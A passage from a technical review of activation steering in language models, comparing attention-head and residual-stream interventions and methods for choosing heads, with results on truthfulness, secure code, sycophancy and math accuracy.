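where *S* is the set of selected heads in that layer. The whole method adds one fixed vector of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream in each layer that contains a selected head. It needs no access to the heads once these vectors exist. The released model *honest_llama_7B* has the intervention built into its weights, with the same 48 heads and strength of 15.

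Conversely, any vector added to LLaMA-7B's stream between attention and the MLP corresponds to some shift of that layer's 32 head outputs, provided the layer's square attention output matrix is invertible. Steering heads and steering the stream at that point are therefore the same kind of intervention, and the choice of heads only determines which vector the method adds. The equivalence is not exact in models such as Gemma 2, which normalise the attention output before adding it to the stream.

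It helps to compare *b* with the simplest stream-level alternative. Let $\delta^h$ be the raw difference between a head's two class averages, before rescaling. Because the output projection is linear, the mean difference of the whole attention output is the sum of $W_O^h \delta^h$ over all 32 heads. The method of Li and colleagues instead adds

$$b = \alpha \sum_{h \in S} \frac{\sigma^h}{|\delta^h|}\, W_O^h \delta^h$$

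It drops most heads and reweights the rest by $\sigma^h / |\delta^h|$. This ratio is larger where the classes overlap more, so the selected heads that separate true from false least well have their differences magnified most.

Intervening further inside the head can still be equivalent to adding a constant vector to the residual stream. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2025) steers the value vectors that a head averages, or the queries that set its attention weights. Because attention weights add up to 1, adding a vector to every value adds that same vector to the head's output. This again adds a constant to the stream, though one computed from different averages. Steering the queries instead changes which tokens the head attends to, so its effect varies with the text.

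### What selecting heads contributes

Li and colleagues varied the method on LLaMA-7B, using a steering strength of 20 instead of 15. Without steering, the model gave answers that were both truthful and informative about 30% of the time.

| What the method shifts | Direction | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Top 48 heads | Mean difference | 42.3% |
| Top 48 heads | Probe weights | 34.8% |
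| Top 48 heads | Random | 31.2% |
| Selected single coordinates | Mean difference | 39.2% |
| All heads | Mean difference | 35.4% |

Selecting individual coordinates gave a higher score for truthfulness alone than selecting whole heads, but it damaged the model's language modelling more. Whole heads are also a more natural unit, because the coordinates inside a head are largely arbitrary. Rotating them would change which coordinates rank best without changing the ranking of heads.

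The method's results had a standard deviation of about 5 points across repeated runs. If each figure in the table were a single run with that much variation, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The 3.1-point advantage of heads over coordinates could then easily be chance, and even the 6.9-point advantage over steering all heads would be only about one standard deviation.

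The formula may also partly explain the poor result for steering all heads. In a head that carries no information about truth, the two class averages differ only by sampling noise. Rescaling that difference to length 1 produces a full-sized push in a meaningless direction, and steering all heads adds hundreds of these pushes. With raw mean differences, an uninformative head would contribute almost nothing, so dropping it would matter less. Part of the benefit of selecting heads therefore comes from avoiding a problem that the rescaling creates.

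The choice of heads seems to affect the outcome. *REAL* (2025) also used 48 heads and mean-difference vectors but ranked the heads differently, and the steered model scored better on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Probe accuracy can also fail to rank heads. On one task in *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 650 heads tied at perfect accuracy and the method scored 0.0%.

### Why the probe's own weights steer poorly

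The gap between 42.3% and 34.8% drew more attention than the choice of heads, because the probe's weights seem the obvious direction to steer along. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the gap as the earliest sign that reading a property and changing it require different directions.

The earlier example with two readings shows how this can happen. The best probe there had weights (1, −1), although only $r_1$ contained the label and $r_2$ was a copy of content unrelated to it. Steering along (1, −1) therefore changes $r_2$ by as much as it changes $r_1$.

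Whether this hurts depends on what later layers compute from the stream. If they also compute $r_1 - r_2$, the probe's direction is the most efficient one. If they compute $r_1 + 2r_2$, which is still somewhat related to the label, adding the probe's direction (1, −1) changes the result by 1 − 2 = −1, which is the wrong way. Adding the mean-difference direction (1, 0) changes it by +1.

A proof published by EleutherAI, a research group, generalizes this. Suppose the model extracts the concept with an unknown linear predictor that does better on the labels than any constant guess. The predictor's weights then have a positive inner product with the mean difference, so steering along the mean difference always moves the prediction the right way. Steering along any other direction moves the prediction the wrong way for at least one predictor that meets the same condition. The mean difference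 is therefore the best choice in the worst case, though the model's actual predictor may be far from the worst case.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, reach a similar conclusion from a stronger assumption, that every positive example differs from its negative partner by the same vector. Averaging the differences then recovers that vector exactly, while a classifier's weights only approximate it. This result follows almost by definition, and the assumption doesn't hold for real pairs.

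Experiments on the residual stream have mostly given similar results. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models statements about the meanings of Spanish words and shifted the residual stream towards "true" or "false". They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treats a false statement as true with the same confidence as it does a true one. Using directions learned from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

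The size of the push complicates this comparison. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For logistic regression, the length of the push is therefore the length of the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees, the push would be half as long as the mean difference, which may explain some of its weaker effect.

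Scaling by σ, as Li and colleagues do, can have a similar effect. Fitted probes tend to use directions along which activations vary little within each class. In the two-reading example, the standard deviation is 3.3 along the mean difference and 1 along the probe's direction, so at the same α the push along the probe's direction is less than a third as long.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, address this by comparing directions at a fixed side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. They constructed a range of directions running from a fitted probe to the mean difference:

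$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the within-class covariance, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for the covariance, as a fitted probe does, and a very large λ gives Δμ.

They applied these directions to the residual stream of one Llama, one Qwen and one Gemma model. On TruthfulQA, the best probe direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. Both directions had the same side effect, so a smaller push along the probe direction can't explain the gap. For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27–56% more effect. That extra effect shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find the directions matched those used for steering.

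The choice matters less when the classes hardly overlap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a cosine similarity between the two directions of at least 0.98 for compassion, which was easy to separate, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more. Probes on the heads that Li and colleagues steered were at most 83% accurate, so the classes overlapped considerably in those heads.

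### The missing comparison with the stream

Li and colleagues did not steer the residual stream with a mean-difference vector computed from the stream itself. The closest test in their paper is steering all heads, but this rescales each head's difference, so it isn't equivalent to using the mean difference of the attention output. Under that rescaling, their results support steering selected heads rather than all of them. They don't show whether steering heads works better than steering the residual stream.

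Later comparisons have given mixed results. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the mean difference in residual-stream activations at a chosen layer, and in *Steering When Necessary* (2025) it did better than inference-time intervention on multiple-choice tests. Torop and colleagues report that Im and Li compared steering the attention and MLP outputs before and after their addition to the stream, and found steering the stream generally more effective. In models without an extra normalisation, adding the same vector just before or just after that addition gives the same result, so any difference between the two points must come from the vectors and their strengths.

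Genadi and colleagues found the opposite for sycophancy. They steered the model using probe weights as the directions, and measured how often its answer was correct after the user expressed doubt.

| Steering site | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| MLP | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| MLP, random direction | 45.1% | 42.0% |

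Genadi and colleagues conclude that attention heads offer better control, by a large margin in both models. But they compared steering many heads at once with steering individual layers of the stream. They also used probe weights as the steering directions throughout, which may be a worse choice for the stream than for heads. In the MLP, random directions did better than the probes' directions in both models, so high probe accuracy there was not a useful guide to steering.

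A fair comparison between steering heads and steering the residual stream would compute mean-difference vectors for the stream from the same examples and in the same layers as the selected heads. It would tune the strength of each method separately and compare the two at strengths that have the same side effect on unrelated text.

### Choosing heads with a non-linear probe

*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) replaced the linear probe on each head with a small neural network with one hidden layer. Larger networks did worse, probably because they overfitted. The paper also averaged each head's outputs over the last four tokens to train the probes and the last six to compute the directions, whereas the original method used only the last token.

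The shift is still a constant vector for each head, so replacing the probe changes which heads the method steers but not how it steers them. They tested each change on LLaMA-2-7B with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score MC1, the share of questions for which the model rates the correct answer most likely. The last column measures how far steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

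| Version | MC1 | Change on other text (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.5% | 0 |
| Original method | 36.4% | 0.40 |
| Several tokens, linear probe | 43.0% | 0.25 |
| Last token, non-linear probe | 40.8% | 1.40 |
| Several tokens, non-linear probe | 50.2% | 0.43 |

The non-linear probe added 4.4 points with the last token alone and 7.2 points with several. These gains may come from useful heads that the original ranking missed. But the side effect also rose each time, more than threefold in the last-token version, so the new settings may also have steered harder. The researchers chose the numbers of tokens from a grid of TruthfulQA scores, which probably inflates the final figure somewhat. The full method carried over to other tests, raising the score on ARC's science questions from 41.2% to 44.3%, while the original method lowered it to 40.3%.

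Compared with linear probes, non-linear probes raised accuracy most in the first six layers and made truthfulness look more spread out across heads. In those layers, the probe may be combining features that the model combines only later. If so, its accuracy partly reflects the probe's own computation, which is a poor guide to what a constant shift can change.

In the extreme case, the two classes have the same average activation in a head and differ only in how its features combine. A non-linear probe could then be perfectly accurate, but the measured mean difference would be only sampling noise, and rescaling it would push activations far in a random direction. Torop and colleagues avoid this mismatch by ranking each head with a classifier whose weights are that head's mean difference, so they test the same direction they steer with.

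## Whether probe accuracy finds the heads that affect behaviour

A probe tests only whether a head's output separates two classes, even when the probe's weights are used as the steering direction. The effect of steering depends on how changing that output affects the rest of the model, which training a probe doesn't measure. Head knockout measures an effect of this kind directly, and logit attribution estimates part of it.

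### Head knockout

Head knockout sets one head's output to zero and measures the change in the model's behaviour. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, used it to look for the heads that affect whether Llama-3.1-8B writes secure code. They took pairs of finished answers to a coding task, one safe and one with a security flaw, and fed both to the model. Let $L(r \mid p)$ be the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of answer *r* to task *p*. The model's preference for safe code, and the effect of head *h* on it, are

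$$\delta = L(r_{\text{safe}} \mid p) - L(r_{\text{vuln}} \mid p), \qquad \Delta^h = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta^{\,h \leftarrow 0} - \delta\right]$$

where $\delta^{\,h \leftarrow 0}$ is the preference with the head switched off and the average runs over pairs.

Suppose the model gives the safe answer an average log-probability of −0.50 per token and the vulnerable one −0.60, a preference of 0.10 for the safe answer. With the head off, the values are −0.56 and −0.61, so the preference falls to 0.05. The head's effect is this change, −0.05, so the head was promoting safe code.

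Zero is a rather arbitrary replacement for a head's output. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, later layers may depend on that vector, and removing it can disturb the model even if the head has nothing to do with security. Activation patching avoids this by replacing the head's output with its output on another input. Knocking out one head at a time can also miss heads that duplicate each other, because the model may perform almost as well when only one of them is off.

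### Logit attribution and its gradient-based relative

A transformer multiplies the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Since the stream is a sum of writes, each logit is a sum too, if one ignores the final normalisation. Logit attribution scores a head by the part of token *y*'s logit that comes directly from its write:

$$c_y^h = r_y \cdot W_O^h z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \; r_y \cdot W_O^h v_j^h$$

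Here $r_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token *y*, and $v_j^h$ is the head's value vector at position *j*. The right-hand side divides the score among the tokens the head attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to compare how much the system prompt and the user's message each contribute to the first token of a reply.

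One forward pass gives the scores of all heads, but they leave out whatever later layers do with each write. A head in layer 10 may matter only because an MLP in layer 20 responds to it, in which case its score can be close to zero. A gradient-based version replaces $r_y$ with the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the attention output *a* in the head's own layer:

$$\tilde{c}_y^h = \nabla_{a} \log p(y) \cdot W_O^h z_i^h$$

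The gradient at a given point in the model measures how a small change there would affect the prediction through all the later layers. It is a local estimate, so it can be wrong for changes as large as those steering often makes.

### Why the rankings can disagree

Let *M* be any measure of behaviour, such as the preference for safe code, and let *g* be its gradient with respect to one head's output *z*. For small changes, knocking the head out and steering it change *M* by about

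$$\Delta M_{\text{knockout}} \approx -\,g \cdot z, \qquad \Delta M_{\text{steering}} \approx \alpha\,\sigma\; g \cdot \theta$$

where α, σ and θ are the strength, scale and direction from inference-time intervention. Probe accuracy depends on how well *z* separates the classes, and *g* plays no part in it.

Suppose a head outputs (5, 1) for safe code and (5, −1) for vulnerable code. A probe can classify every example from the second entry, and the mean-difference direction is (0, 1). If only the first entry affects behaviour, so that *g* = (1, 0), knocking out the head changes *M* by −5, but steering along (0, 1) does nothing. If *g* = (0, 1), steering works well, but knocking out the head changes *M* by −1 for safe code and +1 for vulnerable code, which averages to zero.

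Knockout can therefore also pick the wrong heads to steer. It measures what a head's present output contributes, whereas steering adds a different vector.

### Secure code in Llama-3.1-8B

Yan and Yao collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs, covering five kinds of vulnerability, and labelled them with the code analyser CodeQL. They trained probes on activations averaged over the whole answer. The best probe on the residual stream reached 71% to 87% validation accuracy, depending on the vulnerability.

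The head probes varied much more. No head reached 65% on path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, while 960 of the 1,024 heads did on improper certificate validation. The stream's advantage on path traversal may come partly from the averaging. Because the stream contains each token's embedding, its average over an answer resembles a count of how often each word appears. This could help the probe because safe and vulnerable programs often call different functions.

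For each vulnerability, they knocked out the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and knockout effect was at most 0.072 in absolute value, which is indistinguishable from zero. In all five cases, the head with the largest effect ranked about 64th or lower by probe accuracy. Five ranks drawn at random from 256 would all be that low about a quarter of the time, so this result is also consistent with the two rankings being unrelated.

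The test covers only the quarter of heads with the highest probe accuracy, and restricting the range this way weakens any correlation between probe accuracy and effect on behaviour. If the two were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3 over all heads, the correlation within that quarter would be about 0.15. The restriction could therefore hide a weak relationship, but not a strong one.

Noise further weakens the probe ranking. For certificate validation, the validation set had only about 157 examples, so each head's accuracy has a sampling error of around 3 percentage points. With 960 heads above 65%, chance must partly determine the order of the top 256.

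A more serious problem is that the correlation uses signed effects. If heads with more accurate probes always had larger effects, but half of them promoted safe code and half promoted vulnerable code, the positive and negative effects would cancel and the correlation would be about zero. Correlating probe accuracy with the absolute size of the effect would better test whether probes find influential heads.

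Steering tests the rankings more directly. Yan and Yao added mean-difference vectors to the residual stream at the layer with the best probe, to the heads with the best probes, or to the heads with the strongest knockout effects. The table shows the percentage of generated programs that CodeQL flagged.

| Vulnerability | No steering | Stream, one layer | Probe-ranked heads | Knockout-ranked heads |
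|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 27.1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 23.5 | 52.9 | 17.6 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 | 39.2 | 23.5 | 19.6 |

They report that using probe-ranked heads reduced vulnerabilities by 3.4 percentage points less than steering the residual stream and 14.6 points less than using knockout-ranked heads. These averages leave out certificate validation, where there was little to reduce. Over all five vulnerabilities, the gaps are 4.3 and 12.0 points. Cross-site scripting accounts for much of the 12.0-point gap, which averages 6.2 points over the other four vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability rate comes from only 51 or 70 questions.

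The choice of settings also affects the comparison. For each method, Yan and Yao tried several numbers of heads and several strengths on the evaluation questions themselves, and kept the setting with the best joint score, which is the share of programs that work multiplied by the share without the vulnerability. The settings were therefore not chosen solely to lower the vulnerability rates in the table. For cross-site scripting, the chosen strength was 1, the weakest available, for the probe-ranked heads and 2 for the knockout-ranked heads, which may explain some of the 35-point gap between them.

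Steering the heads chosen by either ranking gave the same average joint score, 42.2. Steering the residual stream scored slightly higher, at 43.6, and the unsteered model scored 32.3. Steering the knockout-ranked heads removed more vulnerabilities but also broke more code. For code injection, the share of working programs fell from 25.5% to 9.8%.

To limit this damage, the researchers added a second vector for correctness, at heads chosen by how much knocking them out affected correctness. For unsafe deserialization, the vulnerability rate fell to zero and the share of working programs rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. With settings chosen on separate data, the two-vector method still beat the unsteered model's joint score on four of the five vulnerabilities. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison between head rankings with settings chosen on separate data.

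### Scoring the vector that steering will add

*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) applies logit attribution to the steering vector instead of the head's existing output. The goal is to make models solve more mathematics problems when the prompt asks for a direct answer. For each head, the method computes the mean-difference direction $\theta^h$ between prompts that the model goes on to answer correctly and those it answers wrongly. Steering head $h$ at a strength of 1 then adds $W_O^h \sigma^h \theta^h$ to the residual stream.

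They also record the first token of every answer. If $p_+(y)$ and $p_-(y)$ are the shares of correct and incorrect answers that begin with token *y*, the head's score is

$$s^h = \sum_y \big(p_+(y) - p_-(y)\big)\; r_y \cdot W_O^h \sigma^h \theta^h$$

The last factor is the direct change in the logit of token *y*. A head gets a high score if steering it favours tokens that tend to begin correct answers. The score estimates $\sigma\, g \cdot \theta$ from the earlier formula, with later layers left out of the gradient.

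In the paper's example, correct answers often began with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. Suppose 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones begin with "To", while 10% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones begin with a dollar sign. The differences are +0.4 for "To" and −0.4 for the dollar sign. If steering a head raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 0.25, the head's score is 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.25) = 0.3.

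Because the score ignores later layers, it can't fairly compare heads at very different depths. Dutta and colleagues therefore steer the eight highest-scoring heads within a band of late layers. They choose the extent of the band and the steering strength together, using 300 separate problems. For comparison, they steer the eight heads with the most accurate probes in the whole model, also along mean-difference directions. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder competition-style problems.

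| Model and test | No steering | Probe-ranked heads | Heads ranked by logit attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 79.8% |

The paper's text gives Llama's unsteered accuracy on MATH-500 as 40.8%, not 42.4%, but steering the probe-ranked heads lowered accuracy by at least 17 points from either baseline. The headline gain for logit attribution on GSM8K is 16 points averaged over models, but the three gains in the table are 16.9, 13.6 and 38.6 points, which average 23.

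These results are strong evidence that accurate probes can lead to harmful steering, but weaker evidence about the effect of the ranking alone. The two methods drew their heads from different layers, and Dutta and colleagues matched the total length of the added vectors when comparing their own bands but not when comparing their method with probe ranking. For the probe-ranked heads, they tried strengths from 8 to 32 and reported the best result. If they had included very small strengths, the best result should have been close to the unsteered accuracy or above it. The low scores therefore show that the tested strengths were too high for these heads, but not whether weaker steering would have helped.

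Dutta and colleagues observe that the steered model begins to derive an answer instead of stating one, which also limits what the accuracy gain can show about reasoning inside the model. Llama's average answer on GSM8K grew from 93 to 143 tokens, and Gemma's on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, grew from 3 to 51. Writing out the steps is well known to improve accuracy, so much of the gain may come from starting the answer with a word such as "To". A simple control would be to force that first word without changing the activations.

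In one of their Llama settings, they chose a band containing only the last layer. No later layer has attention heads that could carry the effect of steering to other positions, so the intervention can only change the next token's scores and, through the token the model picks, the text that follows. Heads in the last layer are useful places to steer, but the model is unlikely to do its reasoning there.

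### When hundreds of heads are perfect

One *RealControlBench* task was to make Qwen3-8B end every response with the sentence "Hope this helps!" without asking for it in the prompt. Cai and colleagues trained a probe on each of the model's 1,152 heads to distinguish prompts that asked for this ending from prompts that didn't. They tested the probes on 40 validation examples, and 650 heads tied at perfect accuracy. They then steered 48 of the tied heads, but the model never produced the required ending.

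A probe on a head with no information would classify all 40 balanced examples correctly by luck less than once in a trillion attempts, so these heads did detect the instruction. But the probe only had to recognise an instruction in the prompt, which is much easier than obeying one, and many heads could do that by responding to the extra words. So many heads tied that the tie-breaking rule, not probe accuracy, determined which 48 were chosen. The other four instructions, such as writing in lowercase or avoiding commas, also produced ties, with between 643 and 745 heads reaching perfect probe accuracy.

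A better choice of heads might not have improved on the 0% result, since none of the methods that steered the residual stream produced the fixed sentence either, in any of the three models tested. One constant vector may be unable to make a model write an exact sentence at the right moment.

The average over all five instructions is more informative about the choice of heads. Qwen3-8B complied 3.2% of the time both without steering and with steering at the selected heads, but 38.0% of the time with a mean-difference vector added to the residual stream. Steering could therefore raise compliance with most of these instructions, but the probe-ranked heads were poor places to apply it.

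### Selected heads against random heads

Comparing selected heads with random ones tests whether a ranking contributes anything. On MATH-500, Dutta and colleagues steered eight random heads in Llama from the same layers as the selected heads, using the same kind of direction and the same strength. Accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 45.0% for the selected heads and 40.8% without steering. Steering the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%.

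With 500 problems, each of these figures has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, so the advantage of the selected heads is suggestive but not decisive. Part of the advantage may also come from steering the selected heads more strongly. The score is higher for heads with longer steering vectors, so using the same α for both sets would add more to the stream at the selected heads than at the random ones.

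Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found no advantage in steering heads that separate correct from incorrect solutions well. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on an arithmetic puzzle in which it combines numbers to reach a target and can backtrack. By the end of a solution, linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But steering did not consistently improve the answers, whether the researchers chose heads by the distance between the averages for the two classes or at random.

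This is weak evidence against ranking heads by class separation, because nothing else worked either, and every ranking of heads will look equally bad if no available vector can help. In the main comparison of head counts, no setting improved more than 5 of the 256 answers. A mean-difference vector improved 5 and made 4 worse. A vector that Nwadike and colleagues optimised directly to make correct answers more likely also improved 5, and made 3 worse.

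Zeng and colleagues found a much larger difference. They used prompts in which the system prompt and the user's message conflict, for example by asking for different languages. They selected the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the first token's logit than the system's instruction does. In those heads, they multiplied the stored value vectors for the system's instruction by 3.5 and those for the user's by 0.25. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in one version of the test.

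| Heads edited | Obeyed the system prompt | Degenerate, repetitive output |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by logit attribution | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradient × activation | 83.8% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
| All except those selected by logit attribution | 5.4% | 0.38% |

Without any editing, the model obeyed 6.8% of the time. Logit attribution clearly found heads that affect behaviour, since editing all the others did not help. The gradient-based ranking did about equally well, so ignoring later layers made little difference on this task.

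The comparison with random heads is less clear because the selected and random groups may differ in size. The method edits a set of value vectors if it selects any of the four heads that share it. If it selected half the heads independently, it would edit about 94% of these sets. A random group of the same size as the selected one would be a better control. Editing every head worked just as well, so selection mainly helped by preventing degenerate output, which was rare anyway.

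None of these experiments included heads ranked by probes, so they can't show how much better logit attribution is than probe ranking. They also rescaled existing vectors instead of adding a new direction.

### Readable but unhelpful directions in the stream

The gap between reading a property and changing it also appears outside attention heads. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. Liu labelled long incorrect answers as "overthinking" if at least six of ten sampled answers to the same question were correct.

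A linear probe on the residual stream distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the stream with fixed vectors on 1,273 questions and found essentially no improvement in the model's accuracy. The strength of the probe's prediction on a question was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question (*r* = −0.002). The same code did steer the model's tendency to refuse requests, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failure.

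Liu attributes this to the overthinking direction overlapping heavily with directions the model needs for the task. Adding the component shared by different kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing a mean-difference direction from the activations lowered it by 3.6 points, whereas erasing random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to use the information along this direction, but steering along it doesn't improve the answers. The two-entry example above has the same structure, with a large effect from removal and none from steering.

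Timing may be another reason. The probe read the last token of a finished answer, after the model had made its mistake. A probe at the end of the question, before the answer began, reached only 54.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The later activations may mostly record that an answer went wrong, in which case they might not contain anything that could prevent the error.

### The case for ranking heads by probes

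Probing takes little compute because one forward pass per example is enough to probe all the heads. Knocking out each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads on 100 pairs of answers would take 204,800 forward passes. Logit attribution takes about as little compute as probing, but it needs target tokens. These are easy to specify when a behaviour shows in the first word of a reply, but much harder when it depends on a function call two hundred tokens into a program.

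Probe accuracy is also a sensible filter, because steering along a mean difference requires a real difference between the class averages, though such a difference doesn't guarantee that steering will work. The path traversal results are consistent with this. No head separated the classes well, and steering the knockout-ranked heads reduced vulnerabilities by only 5.8 points, while the share of working programs fell by 18.6 points.

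Yan and Yao used probes as a filter, running knockout only on the 256 heads that probes had ranked highest. Their results support using probes to discard most heads and then knockout to rank the rest. The results don't show that probing is unnecessary, and they don't show that it is a good filter either, since some of the other 768 heads may have larger effects.

Probe ranking has also worked, most notably in the original experiments on truthfulness. Even in the comparison by Dutta and colleagues, probe-ranked heads improved Llama's accuracy on GSM8K by 7 points. Probe ranking may have succeeded on truthfulness because the labelled answers closely resembled the text the researchers wanted the model to write. In the failure with "Hope this helps!", the labels described the prompt instead.

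### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would change only how the heads are ranked. Each ranking method would select the same number of heads from the same layers and steer them along the same mean-difference directions. Steering strengths would be set so that each method had the same side effect on unrelated text. The range of strengths would start near zero, and each method would get the same number of trials to tune its strength on data separate from the test questions.

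Several random draws of heads from the same layers should go through the same tuning. It would also be useful to rank the heads by $\sigma\, g \cdot \theta$, using the full gradient and averaging over examples. This scores the vector that steering will add, accounts for later layers and needs only one backward pass per example for all the heads.

The test questions should cover several behaviours, including truthfulness and at least one that the first word of the reply doesn't determine. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two rankings with success rates near 50%, an experiment needs about 1,600 questions per ranking. Using the same questions for both rankings would reduce that number, but probably not to the 274 in the secure-code comparison.

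## What site-specific results show about where information is computed

"Layer 10 computes emotion" can mean four things. Emotion may be *present* at layer 10, so that a probe can read it there. A component of layer 10 may have *written* it there. The model may have *first computed* it there, so that no earlier activation at any position held it in readable form. Or later layers may *use* it, so that changing it at layer 10 would change the output. Probe accuracy is direct evidence only of presence, and how far it supports the other claims depends on the site probed.

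### From a readable site to a claim about computation

In the earlier example "the keys to the cabinet", suppose that a head in layer 5 attends from "cabinet" to "keys" and writes "plural", and that nothing later removes it. Probes on the stream at "cabinet" are then accurate from layer 5 to the last layer, although only one component wrote the property. High accuracy at layer 20 therefore doesn't show which layer wrote it. A jump in accuracy between two neighbouring layers is better evidence, but it shows only where this kind of probe can first read the property at this position.

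An accurate probe on the layer-5 head's output shows that this head wrote something predictive of "plural". But the head only copied that information, which the embedding of "keys" already contains. A layer-12 head could attend from "cabinet" to itself and write "plural" again, and a probe could read it just as well there. An MLP's only source of information is the stream, and a probe would work equally well on its output if the MLP repeated what the stream already holds.

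| Site of an accurate probe | What the accuracy supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The property is present at this position by this layer | Which component wrote it, and when |
| Head write | This head wrote it at this position | Whether the head copied it from another token, or from the same one |
| MLP output | This MLP wrote it at this position | Whether the stream already held it in readable form |

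None of these results shows that the model uses the property.

For a single head, the equations give a stricter limit. Its output is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V \bar{x}_j = W_V \Big( \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, \bar{x}_j \Big)$$

The part in brackets is the average of the normalised streams at earlier positions, weighted by attention. The head's output is a linear function of that average, so anything a linear probe can read from the output, another linear probe could read from the average. A head can still compute something new through where it attends, because its attention weights depend nonlinearly on queries and keys.

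### What a sublayer adds to the stream before it

Conditional probing comes closer to dating a computation. In symbols, the gain that Hewitt and colleagues measure for a site φ beyond a baseline *B* is

$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([B;\, \varphi]) - \text{Perf}([B;\, 0])$$

Perf is held-out performance, the square brackets mean two vectors laid end to end, and the zeros keep the two inputs the same size. Their baseline was the embedding layer. With the stream that enters a sublayer as the baseline instead, the gains are

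$$G_{\text{attn}} = \text{Perf}([x_i^{\ell-1};\, a_i]) - \text{Perf}([x_i^{\ell-1};\, 0])$$

$$G_{\text{MLP}} = \text{Perf}([x_i^{\text{mid}};\, f_i]) - \text{Perf}([x_i^{\text{mid}};\, 0])$$

Suppose a probe on the stream classifies 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly. A probe on one MLP's output gets 880 right, but that output only repeats information already in the stream, so a probe on both still gets 900. A probe on another MLP's output gets 600 right, but that output helps with cases the stream probe gets wrong, so a probe on both gets 950. Ranking the MLPs by their own accuracy would put the first one higher, even though it adds nothing to the stream probe.

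The choice of baseline can also change how a property seems to develop with depth. Hewitt and colleagues probed the recurrent model ELMo for parts of speech. When they subtracted the embedding's score from each layer's score, the first layer had 0.20 bits and the second had 0.16. Conditional probing narrowed the gap, giving 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a transformer, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that most of the information that fades was already available from the word's embedding, while the information that depends on context lasts much longer.

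Because the new stream is $x_i^{\text{mid}} + f_i$, a linear probe on the pair $(x_i^{\text{mid}}, f_i)$ can reproduce any linear probe on the new stream by applying the same weights to both vectors. With unlimited data, the conditional gain is therefore at least as large as the rise in stream accuracy across the MLP. If it is larger, adding the two vectors has made some information unavailable to a linear probe.

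A positive gain is harder to interpret for attention than for an MLP, because the heads may have copied the property from another token. To tell whether the model first computed the property at that token, one also has to probe the positions the heads attended to.

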